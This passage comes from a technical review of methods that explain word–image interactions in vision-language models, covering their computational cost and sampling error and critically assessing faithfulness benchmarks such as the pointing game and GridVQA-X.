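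The amount of computation the Metagame needs depends on how many tokens one hides. In the experiments with grids of photographs, the text named at most four objects, so 16 masked texts were enough, and each heatmap covered all patches at once. Baniecki and colleagues describe the computation as comparable to that of first-order methods but report no timings. Their comparison is plausible for four words, but a ten-word caption needs 1,024 heatmaps. They recommend exact calculation only for fewer than 20 tokens, since even 19 tokens have 524,288 subsets.

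For longer prompts, the method uses a sample of the possible masked prompts. The experiments with Gemma 3 used 32 × (*d* − 1) masked prompts for a prompt of *d* tokens, which is 928 for 30 tokens. The method must also fit a separate regression for each token whose score it divides.

For the image generator FLUX.1, the shortcut reuses stored results and recomputes only the final softmax. With as many as 24 concepts, which have nearly 17 million subsets, evaluating every subset takes seconds on one H100 graphics card. To speed this up further, Baniecki and colleagues average the scores over layers before the softmax instead of after it. This generally changes the result, so the heatmap they divide isn't exactly the one that ConceptAttention produces.

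### Memory limits of second-order gradients

Computing the integrated Jacobians requires the gradients of every entry in the image and caption vectors, and one backward pass gives the gradients of only one entry. With 512 entries per vector, 50 steps and two encoders, that is 51,200 gradient calculations. Software can run many of them in parallel if memory allows.

There can also be too many scores to store. In a base-size CLIP, each patch has 768 numbers and each word has 512. With 196 patches and 30 words, scoring every pair of one patch number and one word number would produce about 2.3 billion scores. Moeller and colleagues avoid this by adding up the scores for each patch-word pair, which leaves 5,880.

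The method can still run out of memory. When Baniecki and colleagues ran its published code on A100 graphics cards with 40 GB of memory, using the version of CLIP with 196 patches, it failed for captions of more than 24 tokens. But Moeller and colleagues had used models of this size, so the limit probably depends on the hardware and on details of the implementation. In the later Metagame experiments, the method ran on the much larger MetaCLIP-2, with short texts and 80 GB cards.

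Integrated Hessians would need one second-order pass per token at each point on the path. For 226 tokens and 50 points, that is 11,300 passes. In the Metagame paper, Baniecki and colleagues write that methods based on input Hessians need a prohibitive amount of computation, but they cite another study for this and give no timings of their own.

### Encoding each masked input once

Among masking methods for dual encoders, FIxLIP reduces computation the most because it masks the image and text separately. Encoding an image takes billions of multiplications, while comparing two vectors of 512 entries takes only about 500. With 1,448 masked images and 1,448 masked captions, the encoders run 2,896 times, and pairing each image with each caption gives 2,096,704 similarity values, or roughly $2^{21}$.

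FIxLIP used a budget of $2^{21}$ values, and Baniecki and colleagues give more masks to the modality with more tokens. For 49 patches and a caption of 12 tokens, their rule gives about 5,900 masked images and 355 masked captions. This takes about twice as many encoder runs as using equal numbers of each, but it covers more of the image's possible masks, which far outnumber the caption's.

The version of FIxLIP with Shapley weights can't use this trick, so it had a budget of only $2^{17}$ (131,072) complete runs. The other version took about the same time, although it had 16 times as many similarity values to fit.

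On SigLIP-2 with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the trick made model inference more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. This implies that inference originally took about 84% of the time. The remaining steps, such as drawing masks and fitting the regression, now take nearly 80%, so a faster model would help little. Baniecki and colleagues had not optimized these steps and expect the gap between the two speedups to shrink. The inference speedup also depends on how many inputs the graphics card can process at once.

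Baniecki and colleagues also prove limits on how much precision one loses by reusing masks to estimate the surrogate's error. With 1,448 masks per modality, the estimate is at least as precise as one from 724 independent runs and at most as precise as one from 2.1 million. Where it falls in that range depends on the example. If nearly all the variation comes from which patches are visible, adding more masked captions hardly helps.

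Models with joint self-attention, such as ViLT, still need a complete run for every value because their patch vectors depend on the visible words from the first layer onward. At an assumed 1,000 runs per second, 2,896 runs take about three seconds, while $2^{21}$ runs take about 35 minutes.

Models like LLaVA fall in between. If the image tokens come first and can't attend to the question, one can store the results for each masked image and reuse them with every masked question. The model still has to process the question and answer for each combination, but these often have far fewer tokens than the image.

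### Shortcuts and what they miss

For an input of 226 tokens, keeping only the 72 with the highest first-order scores reduces the number of pairs the most, from 25,425 to 2,556. Baniecki and colleagues divide the 72 in proportion to the size of each modality, which gives 10 text tokens and 62 patches. The filter also reduces the memory needed for the regression. One common way to solve it uses a square matrix with a row and a column for each unknown, which takes 5.3 GB for 226 tokens and 55 MB for 72.

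This shortcut can drop a token that has strong interactions. Suppose "red" has an interaction of +3 with a patch of the ball and −3 with a patch of a blue bucket, and no effect alone. Its Shapley value is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so it ranks last, although it takes part in every interaction in the model. The two patches have scores of +1.5 and −1.5 and may well be kept, but their interactions with "red" are lost when "red" is dropped. A safer filter would also keep tokens whose effect varies a lot between contexts, even if it averages to zero. This filter needs no extra model runs if the first-order scores come from masking.

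Scoring only cross-modal pairs reduces the number of pairs from 25,425 to 5,880, but it can't show that "hot" and "dog" act together within the caption, or that two patches are redundant. In a regression, any part of the omitted effects that the single-token scores don't absorb becomes noise, so the cross-modal scores are less precise for the same number of runs.

Merging patches keeps the whole input but makes the explanation coarser. If each block of 2 × 2 patches becomes one unit, 196 patches turn into 49. With 30 text tokens, this reduces the number of pairs from 25,425 to 3,081 and the number of triples from 1,898,400 to 79,079. However, the explanation can't show interactions between patches in the same block.

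Another way to reduce computation is to explain a model that divides the image into fewer, larger patches. Most of the FIxLIP experiments use a version of CLIP with 49 patches. That model was trained separately from the 196-patch version and may combine words and objects differently, so an explanation of it can't substitute for an explanation of the 196-patch model.

Searching the fitted scores for important sets of tokens also takes time. FIxLIP's greedy search can take a few minutes for 226 tokens if it covers sets of every size.

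### The cost of precision

Inexact masking methods estimate their scores from a random sample of masks, so the scores change from run to run. The typical error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual measurements divided by the square root of the number of measurements.

Suppose the pair difference for "red" and the ball patch is 2 in half of all contexts and 4 in the other half. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. If each context takes four model runs, the error falls as follows:

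| Contexts | Model runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 128 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 512 | 0.09 |
| 12,800 | 51,200 | 0.009 |

Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and one more correct decimal place takes 100 times as many. In MultiSHAP, going from 32 to 128 contexts halves the error and raises the time from 17.5 to 70.0 seconds. Only about a quarter of the contexts are usable for any given pair, so the error in this example with 128 sampled contexts would be about 0.18, rather than the 0.09 it would be if all of them were usable.

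Wang and Wang write that 32 to 128 contexts give stable estimates. This may be true of averages over 500 examples, but it is doubtful for a single patch and word. They also report that spreading the sample evenly over context sizes reduces the number of contexts needed by about 30%. This is useful, but it is equivalent to only a modest gain in precision with the same number of contexts.

Sampling error is a bigger problem when there are many pairs. If no pair interacted and the errors were normally distributed, about 0.27% of the scores would be more than three standard errors from zero. That is about 16 of the 5,880 cross-modal pairs, or 69 of all 25,425 pairs. People usually look at the strongest interactions first, so they could be looking mostly at noise.

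In FIxLIP, the choice of $p$, the probability that a token stays visible, also affects precision. Baniecki and colleagues say that changing $p$ adds no computational overhead, which is correct for a fixed number of runs. But estimating an interaction requires masks that hide both tokens, and the share of such masks is 25% at $p=0.5$, 9% at $p=0.7$ and 1% at $p=0.9$. If the surrogate misses the model's output by the same amount at each setting, the error of a pair score is proportional to

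$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of independent masks. To match the precision at $p=0.5$, one then needs about 1.4 times as many masks at $p=0.7$ and 7.7 times as many at $p=0.9$. In practice the surrogate may fit better at high $p$, because the masked inputs differ less from one another, and this would offset some of the extra cost.

The simplest way to check whether the budget was large enough is to repeat the whole estimate with new random masks, which doubles the computation. A pair that ranks near the top in only one of the two estimates probably got there by chance.

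## How can one test whether an explanation of interactions is faithful?

An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect, and faithful if it describes what the model computed. For the question "Is the ball red?", a link between "red" and the ball patch is plausible even if the model did not use the photograph. An implausible link, such as one between "red" and a patch of lawn, could still be faithful if the model learned an odd association.

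Many results in earlier sections come from comparing explanations with human judgments, such as boxes people drew around objects or ratings they gave to phrases. These comparisons measure plausibility, and they measure faithfulness only if the model works the way people assume. Kibria and colleagues found that researchers mostly evaluate multimodal explanations unsystematically and pay little attention to what is specific to each modality.

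### Deletion and insertion

Most tests of faithfulness hide tokens, as the masking tests on LXMERT did. A deletion test first hides the tokens that the explanation ranks as most important. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts with every token hidden and reveals them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

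In the three-token example, Shapley values rank the patch first and the two words tied for second. Deleting tokens in that order lowers the score from 8 to 1 and then to 0, and inserting them in that order raises it from 0 to 1, 3 and then 8. No other order does better. But the purely additive model with the same Shapley values has the same best order, so the ranking passes both the deletion and insertion tests in a model with interactions and in one without.

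A ranking of single tokens also can't show which tokens interact. Suppose a model's score rises by 1 when "red" and the ball patch are both visible, and by another 1 when "blue" and the bucket patch are both visible. Each of the four tokens has a Shapley value of 1/2, so they can be ranked in any order, and no order shows that "red" interacts with the ball patch.

Testing one modality at a time can also produce scores that don't depend on how good the explanation is. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) shows this for an extreme case, in which the model is fully confident with either the text or the image alone. Hiding patches then never changes the output while the text is complete, so the deletion and insertion areas are both 1 for any ranking of the patches, whether perfect or random. An area of 1 is the worst possible score for deletion and the best possible score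 for insertion.

Their practical example is less convincing. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", they treat a human-drawn box around the racket as a perfect explanation, but deleting the box's contents hardly changes the output. They blame the metric, but the model may not have relied on the racket. In that case, the metric is right and the box is a plausible explanation but not a faithful one.

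Ky and colleagues also ranked explanation methods twice, once by hiding image patches and once by hiding words. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated overall (Kendall correlation of −0.06) but agreed moderately on MMStar (0.50). Ky and colleagues conclude that such tests are unstable. The rankings may instead differ because some methods rank patches well but words badly.

### Agarwal's criteria

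Agarwal argues that researchers should stop explaining multimodal models one modality at a time. In one of his examples, a speaker uses positive words in a sarcastic tone, and the tone leads the model to predict negative sentiment. An explanation that covers only the transcript would leave out the tone's effect.

The argument is sound for models that combine their inputs, but the evidence he cites is mixed. In one experiment, removing an object's image tokens made it harder for the model to identify the object than removing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest. That is a reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking failed because it left out interactions. He also wrote in 2025 that multimodal models have nothing analogous to circuits, but the circuit tracing in Gemma-3-4B-it described earlier has since weakened that claim.

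The terms "synergistic faithfulness" and "unified stability" come from his paper, which defines them formally but doesn't score existing methods with them. Synergistic faithfulness consists of two tests for each modality:

- Keep only what the explanation highlights in that modality. The output should stay close to the original.
- Remove only what it highlights. The output should change by at least a set amount.

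Both tests leave all other modalities complete, so they are deletion and insertion tests with a different name. A purely additive model can pass them. If a word adds 3 to the output and a patch adds 5, removing either one lowers the output as required, although the two don't interact. When text and image are redundant, a correct explanation fails the second test for the reason Ky and colleagues give.

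Unified stability limits how much an explanation may change when the input changes slightly. Replacing a word with a synonym should hardly affect the explanation of the text, and neither should a tiny change to the image. In Agarwal's example, a captioning model gives the same caption for a photograph of a dog before and after a small perturbation, but the concept scores meant to explain the caption change so much that "memes" ends up above "puppy" and "labrador".

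This criterion can rule out an erratic method, but an explanation that never changes satisfies it perfectly. It can also penalize a faithful explanation, which should change if the perturbation made the model produce the same caption through a different computation.

His third criterion, Granger modality influence, requires the explanation of a modality to change when someone replaces that modality with a neutral input. With $\Delta f_m$ as the change in the output and $\Delta E_m$ as the change in the explanation for modality $m$, the condition is

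$$\Delta E_m\ge\alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m,$$

where $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are constants. Agarwal says this also exposes an explanation that gives the image a role when the model ignores it. The formula doesn't do that, because it sets only a minimum. If $\Delta f_m$ is 0, any change in the explanation is allowed. The paper's abstract describes the criterion differently, as the effect of removing one modality on the explanation of *another*. That version is closer to an interaction, and the Metagame computes something like it for single tokens.

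### A joint test for words and patches

Ky and colleagues use the name "synergistic faithfulness" for a different measure, which applies the pair formula to the top-ranked tokens. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the top share $k$ of the patches and words. Their insertion score is

$$f(I_k,T_k)-f(I_k,\varnothing)-f(\varnothing,T_k)+f(\varnothing,\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for a completely hidden modality. The deletion score is the same calculation starting from the complete input:

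$$f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k)-f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)-f(I,\,T\setminus T_k)+f(I,T).$$

The final measure averages both scores over all values of $k$. In the three-token example, suppose the top-ranked tokens are "red" and the patch. The insertion score is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 and the deletion score is 0 − 1 − 3 + 8 = 4. These are the pair differences from the section on masking with "ball" hidden and visible, respectively.

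Computing the measure with ten steps takes 62 model runs, or about 11 seconds per example. On 200 examples, it had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the Shapley interaction index, which took 281 seconds. For that comparison, Ky and colleagues merged the top-ranked patches into one unit, the top-ranked words into another and the remaining tokens into a few clusters. The correlation therefore shows that the two measures agree on the joint effect of the top-ranked patches and words, but it provides no evidence about individual pairs.

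Ky and colleagues applied the measure to eight explanation methods and a random ranking, on three vision-language models and three benchmarks. AttnLRP averaged 0.102, rollout 0.101 and gradient-weighted rollout 0.099, compared with 0.073 for the random ranking. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, two methods designed for vision-language models, scored only 0.081. They conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful. But rollout produces the same map whatever the answer is and still scored almost as high as AttnLRP, which suggests that the measure depends little on whether a map is specific to the answer. The differences are also small compared with the standard deviations across examples, which were 0.10 to 0.14.

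A bigger problem is that the measure rewards positive interactions, whether or not the model has any. Suppose the output is 1 if the word "ball" or the ball patch is visible, and 0 otherwise. A faithful ranking puts both first, and both scores are then −1. A ranking that puts both last gets 0 at every step before the final one, so this worse explanation scores higher on the new test, even though redundancy was the reason for replacing the older ones.

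None of the eight methods scores pairs of tokens. Ky and colleagues left out MultiSHAP and FIxLIP because they consider them too computationally demanding for long inputs. Even if these two methods were included, the measure would use only a ranking of single tokens, so it couldn't check which word interacts with which patch.

### Two metrics that accept pair scores

The FIxLIP paper extends older metrics to explanations with pair terms. The first is a rank correlation. For each randomly masked input, Baniecki and colleagues compute the model's similarity score and the sum of the explanation's terms for the visible tokens. They then measure how closely the scores and the sums agree in how they rank the masked inputs. Heatmaps have no pair terms, so their sums include only single-token scores.

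Baniecki and colleagues use ranks because heatmaps are not on the same scale as the model's output, but ranks discard a lot of information. In the three-token example, with all eight masks weighted equally, FIxLIP's surrogate and plain Shapley values, which contain no interactions, both have a rank correlation of about 0.98 with the model. But the share of variance explained is 0.99 for the surrogate and 0.16 for the Shapley values. Baniecki and colleagues also report this share, though only for the game-theoretic methods.

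For CLIP on photographs from MS COCO, the methods not based on game theory had rank correlations of around 0.5, well below FIxLIP's. The comparison favours FIxLIP because FIxLIP fits its scores to the same kind of masks that the test uses. It is a good check that the fit worked, but weak evidence against methods with other aims.

The second metric is the area between insertion and deletion curves. For each number of tokens, one uses the explanation to find the sets with the highest and lowest total scores, then runs the model on both. The metric adds up the differences between the two outputs, and a random explanation scores 0. With pair terms, the best set of three tokens may not contain the best set of two, so ranking individual tokens is not enough to find these sets. In the example with "red" and "blue", pair scores identify a matching word and patch as the best set of two. The single-token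 scores are equal, so using them alone means choosing a set at random, and only two of the six possible sets are matching pairs.

FIxLIP did best on this metric, averaged over 1,000 inputs. It also found tokens whose removal raised the similarity, which the gradient-based methods did not. The integrated Jacobians of Moeller and colleagues did poorly, and Baniecki and colleagues think this is because they score only cross-modal pairs. In the three-token example, such scores give any token on its own a total of 0, so they can't show that the patch alone raises the output and the words alone don't.

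### The pointing game

The third metric uses the same kind of collage as the Metagame experiments, with four ImageNet photographs and a text that names one to four of the objects. An explanation should give a word positive scores with the patches of the right photograph and negative scores with the others. The metric is the share of the total that does so:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\sum_k\bigl(\text{positive scores inside photograph }k+|\text{negative scores outside it}|\bigr)}{\sum_k\text{absolute values of all scores for word }k},$$

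where $k$ runs over the named objects. The results for CLIP with patches of 32 by 32 pixels are averages over 500 inputs:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | .61 | .43 | .33 | .28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | .68 | .45 | .33 | .28 |
| Shapley values | .70 | .56 | .46 | .37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | .73 | .88 | .89 | .92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | .83 | .82 | .84 | .86 |
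| FIxLIP, weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.7$ | .83 | .81 | .83 | .85 |

The heatmap methods' scores decline almost entirely because they use the same heatmap for every word. If a heatmap has only positive scores and lies entirely on the named objects, each highlighted patch is correct for one word and wrong for the rest. Such a map scores 1 with one object, 1/2 with two, 1/3 with three and 1/4 with four. The measured .28 is slightly above 1/4, so the implementation probably differs a little from this calculation. The low scores show that one heatmap can't match four words to their separate objects, but they don't show that it misrepresents CLIP. The same two methods did far better in the Metagame experiments, which recomputed the map with words hidden.

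The method of Moeller and colleagues computes only cross-modal scores, leaving out single-token effects and pairs within a modality. These omissions cause it to fail on deletion, but they do not lower its score in the pointing game, which counts only cross-modal scores. This is why the method scores highest in that game when there are two or more objects.

Baniecki and colleagues say a random explanation would score 0.25. That is right if all its interaction scores are positive, since one photograph in four is the correct one. But if the signs are also random, half of the interaction scores inside the correct photograph and half of those outside it count as correct, so the explanation would score 0.5. FIxLIP and the method of Moeller and colleagues are still far above 0.5, though their lead over a random explanation is smaller than the table suggests.

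Baniecki and colleagues designed both FIxLIP and these metrics, so independent tests would carry more weight. The pointing game also assumes that CLIP matches words with the right objects. FIxLIP's link between "doll" and the printed word "dollar" may have been an accurate finding, but it would count as a mistake in the game. With four objects, SigLIP-2 scores .89 and CLIP scores .85. Baniecki and colleagues describe SigLIP-2 as the model that can be explained more faithfully, but it may just be better at telling the objects apart.

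### Inputs that the model never saw

Tests that hide tokens run the model on unnatural inputs, so the output may fall because the input is damaged rather than because evidence is missing. Suppose a model gives an answer a score of 8. Hiding any single patch of lawn leaves the score unchanged, but hiding any two makes the model fail and output 0. The interaction between two patches is then 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8, so they look strongly redundant even though neither contains evidence for the answer.

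A deletion test that uses the same black or grey squares would confirm this result because it has the same flaw as the explanation. It is therefore worth hiding tokens differently in the test, for example with blur if the explanation used average colours. If the ranking of methods changes, the choice of replacement is probably part of the reason.

Keeping most tokens visible makes the inputs more natural, but it also determines which method scores better. FIxLIP with $p=0.7$ did better when no more than half of the input was missing, and FIxLIP with $p=0.3$ did better when more was missing, so neither is more faithful in general. A single area under the curve does not show this difference.

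One could also retrain the model on masked inputs, as Janizek and colleagues did with simulated data. Masked inputs are then familiar to the model, but the test is of a new model, which may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

### Controls: random weights and additive models

A parameter-randomization check replaces some or all of a model's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation barely changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. For example, an explanation map that still traces the outline of a ball on grass might reflect the contrast between the ball and the grass.

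Masking methods are likely to pass a test that randomizes the model's weights, because they compute their scores from the model's outputs, and random weights change those outputs. The test is more useful for methods with an outside component. H-Sets, for example, takes its segments from a separate program, so its groups could still follow the shapes of objects when the classifier's weights are random.

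An explanation method's scores should change with the model's weights, but this is only a minimum requirement. A method that reported every interaction at half its true size, or always swapped two words, would still meet it.

For cross-modal scores, a model without cross-modal interactions is a stricter control. One can add the output of a text classifier to that of an image classifier and explain the sum. Every word-patch interaction is 0 when measured on this sum, so any nonzero score is an error. A composite method that reports strong links in such a model would be measuring something other than interaction. The model would also provide the reference value that MultiSHAP's synergy ratio lacks.

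### GridVQA-X: two models with different habits

Agarwal suggested building artificial tasks in which researchers know what each modality contributes. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026), which Agarwal co-wrote, does this with grids of coloured shapes and questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" Here the red squares are the targets and the blue circle is the anchor. Questions have up to three anchors, and some are about whether a target exists instead of how many there are.

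The benchmark has two versions of the data. In one, the generator places decoy red squares on the wrong side of the circle, so a model that ignores "left of" and counts all red squares will usually be wrong. In the other, no red squares are on the wrong side, so counting them all always gives the right answer.

Questions with several anchors need more care, because a model might apply one condition and ignore another. Let $V_i$ be the positions that satisfy the condition for anchor $i$. For each anchor $k$, the generator finds the positions that satisfy every condition except that one,

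$$C_k=\Bigl(\bigcap_{i\ne k}V_i\Bigr)\setminus V_k,$$

and puts at least one decoy there if the region isn't empty. A model that drops condition $k$ then counts too many targets. In crowded grids with two anchors, ignoring either one gave the right count only about 16% to 17% of the time.

Belsare and colleagues trained the same architecture, a transformer called MDETR, on each version of the data. The reasoning model, trained with decoys, answered 98% to 100% of each type of question correctly. The shortcut model answered every question correctly on its own data but only 49% on the data with decoys. On that data, it was still right on every question about a single kind of object without positions, such as "Is there any red circle?", and on 80% to 100% of the questions that compare two counts, depending on the type. This is good evidence that the two models work differently, which makes them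 more useful for testing than a model whose workings are unknown.

They then compared heatmaps with masks of the targets and anchors. The table shows results on sparse grids for counting questions that have one anchor and depend on both colour and shape. "Relevance" is the percentage of the map's total that falls on the mask. "Overlap" is the area shared by the mask and the map's highlighted region, as a percentage of the area they cover together.

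| Method | Relevance: reasoning / shortcut model | Overlap: reasoning / shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| DIME | 29.6 / 26.3 | 25.9 / 21.4 |
| MultiSHAP | 60.4 / 71.4 | 51.1 / 50.9 |
| MultiViz | 47.9 / 47.8 | 5.2 / 7.4 |

MultiViz, which uses second derivatives, fails most clearly, with an overlap of about 10% or less for all question types. DIME's maps are diffuse, so their relevance increases with the size of the mask. For simple counting questions, relevance rose from 26.7% in sparse grids to 41.4% in crowded ones, while overlap stayed about the same.

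MultiSHAP locates objects best but also highlights the decoys. Its relevance is higher for the shortcut model, but the table compares each model on its own pictures, and the shortcut model's pictures have no decoys to highlight. The method would therefore score higher there even if both models worked the same way, so the scores don't support Belsare and colleagues' conclusion that it favours the shortcut model. Their conclusion that MultiSHAP can't represent the spatial condition doesn't follow either, because the method averages over contexts in which the circle or the word "left" is hidden. In those contexts, even the reasoning model can't rule out the decoys, so the model's links to them may be real.

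It is fairer to compare both models on the pictures with decoys. Belsare and colleagues test the shortcut model on these pictures and report that DIME's diffuse maps still cover the correct targets. Hiding a single decoy can make the contrast sharper, because the shortcut model should then count one fewer red square while the reasoning model's count should stay the same.

The claim that the masks are the unique correct explanation is also too strong. It assumes that changing a distractor doesn't change the answer, which is true unless the change turns the distractor into a red square on the correct side. When the answer to an existence question is "no", the evidence is that no such square appears anywhere on that side, and a target mask cannot show this.

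### Does a shortcut count as an interaction?

Belsare and colleagues tested two scores that cover whole modalities, EMAP and InterSHAP. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to cross-modal interaction, a result they call "hallucinated synergy". (Their main text wrongly describes EMAP as a search for the smallest adversarial change to an input, but their appendix describes it correctly.)

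The result is correct by the definition used here. The question specifies which shapes to count and the picture shows how many there are, so the shortcut model needs both. The model doesn't use the relation between objects, but it still combines the word "red" with the red squares. EMAP measures how much the modalities interact, but it can't show whether that interaction is spatial reasoning.

In their other test, they expect the interaction score to rise with the number of anchors, because the reasoning becomes more complex. When the number of anchors went from one to three, EMAP's score fell from 0.821 to 0.673 and InterSHAP's from 0.921 to 0.629, which they count as failures. But these scores are shares, so if the output depends entirely on the combination of question and picture, the share is already 100% with one anchor and can't rise. More anchors may produce interactions among more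 tokens without increasing the total share. A fair test of complexity needs a method that reports how many tokens interact in each group.

The benchmark is also limited to simple shapes and spatial relations, as Belsare and colleagues acknowledge. A method that passes it could still fail on photographs.

### Can people predict what the model will answer?

*MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations by asking people to predict a model's answer from them. This measures how useful an explanation is to people. It differs from a test of plausibility because the correct response is the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

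MultiViz is a visualization tool that explains a prediction in stages. For cross-modal interactions, it takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to one word, adds up the gradient's entries, and computes how that sum changes with each part of the image. For the word "birds", this can highlight the birds in a photograph. The derivative describes the model's behavior only near the actual input, so it can miss an interaction if the output has levelled off there.

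Each group of three people saw a different amount of information. The table shows the percentage of predictions they got right for LXMERT on questions about images (VQA 2.0), a model called LRTF on film genres (MM-IMDb), and a transformer called MulT on sentiment in videos (CMU-MOSEI):

| Information shown | VQA 2.0 | MM-IMDb | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance within each modality | 55.0 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
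| + cross-modal interactions | 65.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| + inputs that activate the model's main features | 61.7 | 56.7 | 78.3 |
| + other examples that activate them | 71.7 | 61.7 | 100.0 |
| + weight of each feature in the prediction | 81.7 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

Agreement between people also rose on VQA 2.0, from 0.39 with the first stage alone to 0.86 with all five, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

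The cross-modal stage added 3.7 to 10 points. With three people per group, this could easily be chance, especially since the standard deviation reached 17.6 points in one group. The clearest improvement on CMU-MOSEI came with the similar examples, which may have helped people guess the answer without understanding how the model combined its inputs. The paper's text gives 21 participants in seven groups, but the table's caption gives 15, which fits the five groups shown.

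Liang and colleagues also asked users to name the concepts that features represent and to analyse errors, and presented a case study of debugging a model. None of these tasks requires knowing the size or sign of an interaction. A more direct task would show people the model's output for the complete input, for the input with a word hidden, and for the input with a patch hidden, then ask them to predict the output with both hidden. Adding the two changes to the original output gives the right answer only if the word and the patch don't interact, so a useful interaction score should help people correct that sum.
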